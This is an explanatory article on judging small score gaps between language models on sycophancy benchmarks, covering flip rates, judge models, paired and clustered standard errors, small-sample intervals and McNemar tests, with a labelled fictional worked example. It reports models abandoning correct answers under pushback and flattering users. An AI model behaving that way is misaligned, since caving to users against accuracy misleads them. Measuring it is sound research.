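# Judging small differences between language models on sycophancy and other scored benchmarks

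## What does a gap of a few points between two models tell us?

A benchmark for language models is a set of items (questions or scenarios), a fixed way of putting them to a model, and a rule that turns each reply into a number. The model's score is the average of those numbers. Developers and researchers rank models by these scores, and neighbours in a ranking are often only a few percentage points apart. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, notes that researchers usually print the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead over the next one is more than noise.

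Some benchmarks score sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, defer to or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Suppose one model gives way to a mistaken user in 24% of trials and another in 21%. The 3-point gap may reflect a difference between the models, but it may also come from the choice of questions, the kinds of user in the prompts, the wording, chance in sampling the replies, or the scorer. To tell these explanations apart, we need to be clear about what the score counts and then use some statistics.

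### Three ways to put a number on sycophancy

The most common way to measure sycophancy is to push back on a model's answers. A scripted user objects without offering new evidence, and the researcher measures the share of answers the model abandons, called the flip rate. In a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, the user asked only "are you sure?". Ten models changed 46% of their classifications on average across seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark.

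Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that a flip rate counts a model correcting its own mistake the same as a model dropping a right answer. Models also change their answers when nobody objects. In some of the paper's arithmetic tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers under no pressure. Huang and Zhang therefore replay each conversation with the user's objection and again with that line deleted, and subtract the second flip rate from the first.

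*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats a flip as the result of how strongly the user's suggestion pushes the model and how much the model favored its first answer over the suggested one beforehand. A model with a low flip rate may have started with stronger preferences for its first answers, so the low rate alone does not show that it resists users better.

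Other studies measure how often, or how far, a model's answer moves towards an opinion the user has stated. Researchers ask the same question with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, then compare the replies. Perez and colleagues (2023) put the opinions into generated biographies of the user. The method works for politics or taste, where no answer key exists, but in those cases nobody can say whether the change made the answer worse.

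Researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, to rate replies for flattery and softened criticism, because these behaviors don't involve a change of answer that could be checked. The judge may, for instance, score replies from 0 to 100 or use a rubric with separate entries for flattery and for avoiding disagreement.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorted 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's claims and opinions or to the user as a person, and by how openly it defers. Papers could fall into several categories, and two fell into none.

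| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | User's traits | User's emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (contradicts the facts, praises, endorses) | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit (omits, hedges, softens the tone) | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of the researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what it is. A single researcher's rating had a reliability of 0.184, where 1 is perfect, although the average across all of them was very stable, with a reliability of 0.960. Dropping a correct answer after pushback got the highest average rating. Implicit deference to the person, such as a softened tone, averaged 0.14, close to neutral.

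This disagreement affects how models rank. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures whether they validate users and accept their framing when asked for advice. Those two benchmarks differ in many ways, so Huang and Zhang's evidence is cleaner. They gave ten models the same moral questions in the same format and varied only the user's line. How the models ranked when the line asserted the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to how they ranked when it merely challenged the answer. The average rank correlation between the two kinds of line was −0.01, compared with 0.82 and 0.88 among lines of the same kind. GPT-5-mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion and by 4.7 when the user voiced a hedged doubt.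 Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. A gap between models on one of these measures is therefore poor evidence about the other, however precisely it is measured.

### A fictional comparison

Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 300 items. Each item has a known right answer, and the user insists on a wrong one. Every item appears under 10 user personas, short descriptions of the person asking, such as a retired engineer or a first-year student. That makes 3,000 combinations of item and persona, called cells. Each model gives one reply per cell, and a judge marks the reply as caving in or holding firm.

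| | B caves | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caves | 225 | 495 | 720 |
| A holds | 405 | 1,875 | 2,280 |
| Total | 630 | 2,370 | 3,000 |

Model A caves in 24% of the 3,000 cells and model B in 21%. They behave alike in 70% of cells. A alone caves in 495 cells (16.5%) and B alone in 405 (13.5%), so the 3-point gap comes from a difference of 90 cells. B may be less inclined to cave than A, or a different set of items, personas or replies might have put A ahead.

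### Standard errors, p-values and intervals

The standard deviation describes the spread of individual scores around their average. If every reply scores 0 or 1 and half of them score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5. The standard error describes how far the average would typically land from its true value if the whole experiment were repeated many times. For independent items, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. Adding items therefore shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged. An unlabelled "±" after a benchmark score is close to useless because the reader cannot tell whether it shows how much the personas differ or how well the experimenter knows the average.

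*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. The standard error of A's score is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, or 5 questions in 100. Another equally good set of 100 questions could easily have changed A's score by more than the 2-question gap between the models. This is true even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question.

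A significance test of a gap starts with a null hypothesis, usually that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true difference and the test's assumptions held. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The test can produce a false positive (Type I error), which means finding a difference when there is none, or a false negative (Type II error), which means missing a real one. If the assumptions hold, the threshold sets the rate of false positives among models that are truly tied. The rate of false negatives depends on the size of the true gap and the amount of data. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference.

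People often misread p-values, and training helps only a little. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) describes a test that Gigerenzer reported in 2004. Psychology students and staff saw the result of a simple comparison, with p = 0.01, and six false statements about what it meant. None of the 44 students rejected all six statements, compared with 4 of the 39 professors and lecturers who did not teach statistics and 6 of the 30 who did.

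The most common mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014) explains that it cannot be, because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true. The phrase "due to chance" is misleading in the same way because it leaves out this assumption. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) expands the phrase to "due to chance under the null hypothesis".

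The share of significant results that are false can be much higher than the 5% significance threshold. In a hypothetical study, researchers compare 100 pairs of models, and 80 of the pairs do not truly differ. At a 5% threshold, about 4 of those 80 come out significant. If the tests detect half of the 20 true differences, they add 10 more significant results. About 4 of the 14 significant results, or 29%, are then false.

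A p-value does not measure the size or importance of a gap either, and *Probably a discovery* (2011) lists the belief that it does among its misreadings. With enough items, even a gap of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant. According to the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, reproduced in *The Waves and the Sigmas* (2016), a small value casts doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation. A common assumption is that the scores are independent. In the fictional comparison each item appears ten times, so an analyst who treats the 3,000 replies as independent may get a small p-value from that mistake alone.

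A confidence interval is usually more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of gaps in percentage points. The procedure used to calculate a 95% interval covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. Miller's guide gives an example with two made-up models, Galleon and Dreadnought. On a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions, Galleon leads by 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, it trails by 3.1 points, with an interval from −7.2 to +1.0. The coding gap is larger, but it may not be a real difference because its interval includes zero.

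### What can move a gap besides the models

Each part of a benchmark run could have come out differently, and there are five parts to worry about in a sycophancy comparison.

The gap between two models depends partly on which questions the benchmark includes, because some suit one model and some the other. This is data noise. There is also prediction noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that evaluators often treat language models as deterministic functions, even though sampling and even hardware affect their output. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most likely next word every time, does not fully remove this noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work in which accuracy at temperature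 zero still varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

Tasks with equal average scores can have quite different mixtures of data noise and prediction noise. *New Report*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but the questions differed a lot. When the models judged whether arguments were valid, the questions were more alike and the answers to each one were less consistent. Collecting more replies per question would therefore help more on the argument task, while adding questions would help more on the table task.

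The rest comes from the personas, the wording and the judge. A model may defer to a user who claims to be a doctor but not to one who claims to be a student. It may change its answer when told "I think you're wrong" but not when asked "are you sure?". The judge may also count a polite hedge as giving in.

Messing measured how much such sources contribute to a score and found that the shares depend heavily on the benchmark. On a set of 141 safety items, the choice among three judges produced 43.8% of the variance in the average score, disagreements between judges over particular items produced another 16.7%, and prompt wording produced less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key rather than a judge, differences among items produced about 80% of the variance. Other measurements also suggest that judges are a large source of variance on benchmarks that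 use them. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance on one conversation benchmark, in its default set-up, to differences between judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 44.7% of the variance in single ratings was noise within the same question.

These shares describe single scores, not the gap between two scores. A persona that makes both models cave in 5 points more often raises both scores but doesn't change the gap. The gap changes when a persona, a phrase or a judge affects A and B unequally. A source of variation that looks large in a table of scores may therefore matter little in a comparison, and one that looks small may matter a lot.

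Adding items also does not remove the error that comes from using only one judge and one wording. The judge's biases and the wording's effects are the same with 30,000 items as with 300. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored these sources of error covered the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an average that was slightly off.

### These items, or items like them?

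Which of these sources belong in the error bar depends on what the comparison is meant to show. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that most reports treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This can happen when one model is better on the benchmark's questions but the evidence that it would also be better on new, similar questions is weak.

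It is reasonable to stick to the fixed set when its items are all that matter. Wang mentions a driving test with published questions, and specific open problems that someone wants solved. A company might likewise keep a list of conversations that went badly and want to know only which model handles them best. The choice of items then adds no uncertainty, so of the two kinds of noise that Wang measures, only prediction noise remains.

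A more principled argument against these error bars is that nobody drew the benchmark items at random. Authors write, borrow or generate items and keep the ones they like. Miller calls the super-population that the questions supposedly come from "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and it is odd to calculate a precise error bar for a population that nobody can identify.

The case for the larger set is that hardly anyone cares about the 300 items themselves. Users will bring their own mistakes, and a buyer choosing between A and B wants to know how the models will treat those. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) says that a conclusion about the larger set should generally hold on a new test with the same spread of difficulty. If the conclusion covers only the 300 items, there is no reason to expect this, and a lead could vanish in the benchmark's next edition even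 if nobody made an error.

The sentence "B is less sycophantic than A" mentions no items, so it seems right to read it as a claim about more than the items tested. But those items weren't drawn at random, so the standard error covers only items of the kind collected. We can't use it to generalize from tests where users challenge a model's answer to tests where they state an opinion, and Huang and Zhang found the rankings on the two almost unrelated. We also can't use it to generalize from factual questions to flattery.

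An analyst can also decide separately for each source of variation whether to treat it as a sample from a larger set or as fixed. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as samples, but judge models and temperatures as fixed, reasoning that researchers usually choose them deliberately. Personas could be treated either way, since a set of ten might represent exactly the customers a company serves or be a rough stand-in for everybody.

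The fictional comparison can support several claims. The narrowest is that A tends to cave in more than B on these 300 items under these 10 personas, with uncertainty coming from the judge and from having only one reply per cell. A broader claim also covers other items of the same kind, put by the same ten personas, and a still broader one covers users whom none of the ten describes. The estimate is 3 points for each claim, but its standard error generally grows as the claim broadens, so whether 3 points is enough depends on which claim someone wants to make.

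## How is the uncertainty of a gap calculated?

The standard error of the 3-point gap between models A and B depends on whether the analyst accounts for both models having answered the same prompts, and on what the analyst treats as an independent observation. Miller set out the long-established formulas for language model evaluations, from the case of one model's average to the gap between two models on groups of related questions.

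### One model's average

Suppose a benchmark has n items and a model scores sᵢ on item i. Write s̄ for the average of the n scores and Σ for a sum over all items. The variance of the scores is the square of their standard deviation:

Var(s) = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)

The standard error of the average is

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

If every score is 0 or 1, as with holding firm or caving in, the average is a proportion and the formula shortens to

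SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄) / n)

Model A caves in 24% of 3,000 cells. If the cells were independent, the standard error of that rate would be √(0.24 × 0.76 / 3,000), or 0.78 percentage points, and the standard error of model B's rate would be 0.74.

The short form works only for yes/no scores. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used it throughout, including on benchmarks that give partial credit, where it tends to make the error bars too wide.

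Some evaluation tools get the standard error by bootstrapping instead. They draw n items from the benchmark at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the average. They do this thousands of times to measure how much the average varies. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many items, but it is useful when the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

### Pairing the two models

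An analyst who has only the two averages and their standard errors can still work out the standard error of the gap:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

For the fictional comparison, this gives a standard error of 1.08 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score, here 3/1.08 = 2.8. A z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

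This calculation would be right if A and B had answered different questions. Since they answered the same ones, the analyst can subtract B's score from A's on each item, call the difference dᵢ, and treat the differences as the data:

SE(paired) = √(Var(d) / n)

In the example, d is 1 in the 495 cells where only A caves, −1 in the 405 where only B caves, and 0 in the other 2,100. The variance of d is 0.299, so the standard error is 1.00 point and z is 3.0.

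The paired standard error is smaller because

Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of the two models' scores. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two models tend to score high on the same items and low on the same items. Some mistaken users are simply more convincing than others, and both models cave to them more often. If a different draw of items had included more of these users, both scores would have risen and the gap might hardly have changed. The unpaired formula ignores this and counts the shared variation as uncertainty about the gap.

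How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the two models' scores. If the scores are equally spread, the variance of the gap falls by exactly the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 cuts it in half. (Miller's own illustration has a correlation of 0.5 and reports a reduction of a third, but this looks like an arithmetic slip. The variance there should fall from 1/6 to 1/12, not to 1/9.)

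Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbours among the top ten models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. In a separate set of 40 comparisons between small open models, an unpaired test would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one.

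In the fictional comparison, the correlation is only 0.14, so pairing shrinks the standard error by about 7%. One possible reason is that the models give in to the user on different items. Another is prediction noise, the random part of each model's reply. This noise is independent between A and B, so pairing can't cancel it. Only the models' underlying tendencies on each item contribute to the covariance.

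Pairing can also reduce the standard error without changing which gaps are significant. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), six small open models answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a gap from about 1.57 points to 1.28, but 5 of the 15 gaps were significant either way. If two models' scores were negatively correlated, pairing would increase the standard error, and the larger figure would be correct.

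Pairing needs scores for each item. Many developers publish only averages, which leaves outsiders with the unpaired formula.

### Ten replies are not ten items

The calculations that gave 1.08 and 1.00 treat the 3,000 cells as independent, but the cells come from only 300 items. If A is lenient toward a particular mistake about tax law, it will probably be lenient whether the user is a retired engineer or a first-year student. Replacing that item would change all ten differences together.

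Statisticians call such a group of related scores a cluster. The usual clusters in benchmarks are questions about the same passage of text, or translations of the same problem. For one model's average, Miller gives the clustered standard error as

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, and n is the number of scores. The sum pairs each score i with every other score j in its cluster, so it counts each pair twice. A pair adds to the total if both scores are above average or both are below it. When scores within a cluster are unrelated, the pairs' contributions roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. When all the scores in a cluster are identical, the cluster counts as one observation.

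Miller computed both versions on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | What a cluster shares | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Because of the square root in the formula, a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Cluster size probably explains part of the contrast with RACE-H, since DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has between three and four. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the ratio averaged 1.4 with moderately related questions and 2.1 with larger clusters of more closely related questions.

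These ratios describe one model's average and don't carry over to a gap. A difficult passage lowers both models' scores on all its questions, which matters a great deal for each average but may cancel in the difference. For the gap, the question is whether the differences cluster. Miller's formula for this case combines pairing and clustering:

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄))

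Here d̄ is the average difference, and the sum runs over all pairs within a cluster, including each difference paired with itself.

When clusters are equal in size, it is easier to average the differences within each cluster and treat those averages as the data, which gives practically the same standard error. In the fictional comparison, this means averaging the ten differences for each item to get 300 item-level gaps. If these gaps have a standard deviation of 22 points, the standard error is 22/√300 = 1.27 points, and z is 2.4.

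| Calculation | Standard error | z | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 3,000 cells | 1.08 | 2.8 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 0.005 |
| Paired, 3,000 cells | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0.003 |
| Paired, clustered by item | 1.27 | 2.4 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 0.02 |

A claim about other items of the same kind should rest on the third row. The first two rows overstate the evidence because they treat ten results from one item as if they came from ten different items. If the ten differences for each item were independent, averaging them would give item-level gaps with a standard deviation of about 17 points. The actual standard deviation is 22 points because some items favor A under most personas while others favor B. At the other extreme, if persona and chance made no difference, each item would give the same result ten times and the standard deviation would be 55 points. The standard error would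 then be 3.2 points, which is larger than the 3-point gap.

So we can't judge how strong the evidence is from the table of 3,000 cells we started with. The same 495 and 405 disagreements can give a z-score of 3.0 or one below 1, depending on how they are spread over the items.

### How much clustering changes a gap

The correction for clustering varies widely between pairs of models. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters and computed how much clustering inflates the variance of the gap for each of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten. The median factor was 1.88, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Clustering made no difference for two pairs. For the fourth- and fifth-placed models, it multiplied the variance by 31.5 because their gap came mainly from particular subjects. Kotawala's figures imply that their 6.6-point gap drops from about 15 standard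 errors to about 2.6.

I don't think that last number should automatically replace the first, though. Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever was drawn separately when the benchmark was built. A passage of text fits this description, but it is less clear that the 14 subjects do, since someone who only wants to compare the models on those subjects can treat them as fixed. Fourteen clusters are also very few to estimate from, and Kotawala presents the calculation as a test of how sensitive the rankings are.

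The choice is easier when one item appears in several versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests a model on several paraphrases of each question and uses a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole questions with all their paraphrases. The equivalent in the fictional comparison would be to redraw whole items with all ten of their cells.

Clustering can widen confidence intervals without changing a ranking. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, compares proposals in 200 groups of six pairs each, and the pairs in a group share proposals. Redrawing whole groups made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the models ranked in the same order as before in all 10,000 redraws.

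The calculation of 1.27 in the worked example treats the ten personas as fixed. The 300 cells that share a persona, one for each item, are also linked, so a claim about users in general needs a further calculation.

### What the newer software does

These calculations aren't difficult, but few researchers do them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Several software packages released in 2026 are meant to make the calculations easier.

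One is evalci, a free Python library. It takes a table with one row per item, model and score, which is roughly what evaluation software already produces, and returns the gap, a 95% interval and a p-value in one line. Chandrahas (2026) states in *evalci* that the library contains no new statistical methods.

For paired scores, evalci offers a permutation test and McNemar's test. If the two models were interchangeable, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the permutation test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one. McNemar's test uses only the cells where the models disagree. In the fictional comparison, its large-sample version without the continuity correction gives (495 − 405)/√(495 + 405) = 90/30 = 3.0, the same z-score as pairing cell by cell.

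It therefore has the same weakness. A user who enters the 3,000 cells as 3,000 items will get a p-value that is too small. Using the library's separate cluster bootstrap function would solve the problem, as would averaging the ten replies for each item before comparing the models.

Chandrahas tried evalci on the MMLU scores of nine models in the Llama 3 report and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent scores were not significant after correcting for 36 comparisons. Each of the three gaps is a little over two standard errors by the unpaired formula, so each would have been significant if tested on its own.

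The report gives only averages, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. He argues that a paired test could only have found fewer ties, which is probably right if the questions are independent. But MMLU's questions are grouped by subject, and Kotawala's results show that accounting for this clustering can increase the uncertainty by more than pairing reduces it.

Arawjo's package, evalstats, chooses methods automatically based on the type and amount of data, and detects when a model has answered the same items several times. By default it reports intervals for the paired differences. Much of the package deals with small samples and judge errors, which need other methods. Kotawala's llm-power focuses on how large a benchmark must be, and Miller also gives a formula for this.

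### Overlapping error bars

Charts of benchmark results usually show an error bar for each model's score but not for the gap between scores. Many readers conclude that two models are tied if their error bars overlap.

The difference between two results can be statistically significant even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives an example in which the intervals run from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, and a test of the difference gives p = 0.03.

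Requiring that the error bars not overlap is too strict a test. It adds the two margins of error together, as if both estimates had missed by the full margin in opposite directions, which rarely happens when the errors are independent. If each bar extends 1 point either way, the bars overlap until the gap reaches 2 points, but the margin of error for the gap is √2, or about 1.4. Any gap between 1.4 and 2 points is therefore significant even though the bars overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists got such a case wrong.

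If two models' 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between their scores is significant at the 5% level, provided the intervals are right. This holds for paired data too, because the standard error of a gap cannot exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors.

In the fictional comparison, if we ignore clustering, A's interval runs from 22.5% to 25.5% and B's from 19.5% to 22.5%, so the bars touch. The unpaired p-value is 0.005, so the result is not borderline even though the bars touch. Clustering by item would almost certainly widen both bars and make them overlap, but the paired, clustered gap is still 2.4 standard errors from zero.

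Bars that show one standard error either way lead to the opposite mistake, because a visible space between two bars can look like a clear win when the evidence is weak. These bars cover the true value about 68% of the time in large samples, and *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives 58% for a sample of three. Two bars of equal length stop overlapping when the gap reaches two standard errors of a single score. For independent scores, that is a z-score of 1.4, or p = 0.16.

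Readers therefore need to know which kind of bar a chart shows, and often can't find out. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI companies mostly plot standard errors, often without labelling them. Anthropic, for example, wrote in one caption that the bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems" but didn't say whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, was the only organization Arawjo found that plotted and labelled 95% intervals.

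The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tells authors, in a checklist reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it, and which sources of variation it covers. The sources of variation matter as much as the label, because a correctly labelled 95% interval may still be calculated as if ten replies to one item were independent.

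Labels don't solve the problem of shared items, however. Readers can't recover the paired result from separate bars, because the bars contain no information about the correlation between the models. Pfister and Janczyk (2013), in *Confidence intervals for two sample means*, show this with five made-up ratings under each of two conditions, averaging 4.2 and 6.2. If the ratings came from two separate groups, the margin of error for the difference would be 2.4 and the result would not be significant. If the same five people gave both sets of ratings, their individual changes would be 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2, and the margin would fall to 0.88. The averages and their separate bars look the same in both cases. When the difference is what matters, Pfister and Janczyk suggest plotting it with its own interval, which for models A and B would be a single bar from 0.5 to 5.5 points.

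## What changes when there are few items or the rates are near zero?

The interval of 0.5 to 5.5 points for models A and B extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. We can use it here because, under the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores from the same distribution with finite variance is approximately normally distributed across repetitions, even when every score is 0 or 1.

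The theorem doesn't give a minimum number of scores. It also uses the true spread of the scores, which we have to estimate. With yes/no scores, that estimate depends entirely on the observed rate, so a sample that happens to have too few caves also gives an interval that is too short.

Suppose a model's true rate of caving is 2% and we test it on 50 items. There is a 36% chance that it caves on none of them. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true rate. A "95%" interval therefore covers the true rate only about 64% of the time. With 100 items, coverage rises to about 87%. If the true rate were 50%, the same formula would give about 93.5% coverage with only 50 items, so coverage depends on the number of caves as well as the number of items.

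### How often normal intervals miss

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated benchmarks to measure how often different types of confidence interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 benchmarks at each size: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. In small samples, normal intervals also contained the true value less often than they should when the questions came in clusters and when the simulation compared two models.

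The paper recommends either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval for a single rate. It recommends Bayesian methods for clustered questions and for comparisons, mainly because the good non-Bayesian alternatives are harder to find in standard software.

Bowyer and colleagues call the shortfall "fairly catastrophic", which seems strong for an average of 7.5 misses in 100 instead of 5. That average covers all rates from 0 to 1, and misses are much more common near either extreme. Their Bayesian intervals did well partly because the analysis assumed the same even spread of rates that the simulation used. When they generated the rates differently, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though this problem shrank quickly as the samples grew.

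Miller, by contrast, recommends the normal formulas for any evaluation with finite variance and "a large number of questions", without saying how large. He illustrates them with a coding benchmark of 164 questions, which is within the range that Bowyer and colleagues warn about.

The two papers agree that normal intervals work well on benchmarks with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how few questions are too few, because that depends on the data. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples, so an analyst loses nothing by always using them. This argument is hard to dispute for a single rate.

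When rates are well away from 0% and 100%, the choice between a normal and a Wilson interval often makes little difference. Miller's fictional model Galleon scores 83.6% on the 164 coding questions, and switching from a normal to a Wilson interval moves each end by less than a percentage point. The comparison of A and B has 300 items and rates above 20%, so its normal interval should be about right too.

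### No caves in 100 replies

If a model gives 100 independent replies and none is sycophantic, the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero, but the true rate may not be. A model that gives sycophantic replies 2% of the time would still have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of giving none in 100 replies.

To find an upper limit, we look for the true rate θ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

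(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is 2.95%, so with one-sided 95% confidence we can exclude rates above about 3%, but not lower rates. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies.

This calculation is the one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval. The upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is the true rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have a 2.5% chance. The interval uses exact binomial probabilities, so it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time if the replies are independent. It usually contains the true rate more often than that, so it is wider than necessary.

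The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but changes where the standard error comes from. For each possible true rate θ, we calculate the standard error that θ would imply and check whether the observed rate p lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

The interval contains every θ that passes. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

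The interval doesn't collapse at p = 0, because the rates being checked are above zero and have standard errors of their own.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before we see any data. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible and the model caves k times in n replies, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided we accept the prior.

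| 95% interval | 2 caves in 50 | 0 caves in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian, even prior | 1.2% to 13.5% | 0.03% to 3.6% |

The last three rows differ much less from one another than from the first, so avoiding the normal interval matters more here than picking the best replacement.

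### Nine disagreements against three

Suppose we test two models on 50 items, with one reply per item. Model A caves on 9 items where model B doesn't, and the reverse happens on 3, so the gap is 6 out of 50, or 12 percentage points. The normal approximation to McNemar's test gives z = (9 − 3)/√12 = 1.73 and a p-value of 0.08.

The exact version uses coin-flip probabilities instead of the normal curve. If the models were equally prone to caving, each of the 12 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 9 or more heads in 12 flips is 299/4,096, or 0.073. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.15.

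The two p-values differ because the exact test can produce only a few values. With 12 disagreements, a 9–3 split gives 0.15 and a 10–2 split gives 0.04, with nothing in between. In this case, a 5% threshold gives a false positive rate of only 4%, so the test misses more real differences.

The mid-p test is a compromise that subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 0.054, from the exact p-value, giving 0.09. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference.

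| Test, at a 5% threshold | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 5.4% |

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the normal-approximation test if a slight excess of false positives is acceptable. They advise against ever using the exact test. Evaluators still use it. For example, *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about MRI scanning, applies the exact test when two models disagree on fewer than 25 questions.

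The normal test does surprisingly well here, given the problems that Bowyer and colleagues found. But these false positive rates are for models that are truly tied, and the normal approximation seems to work better for ties than for real differences. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired models of equal ability, the normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage, but the normal intervals fell behind as the true gap grew. This result is somewhat reassuring for anyone comparing models that are close together, at least when their rates are not near zero.

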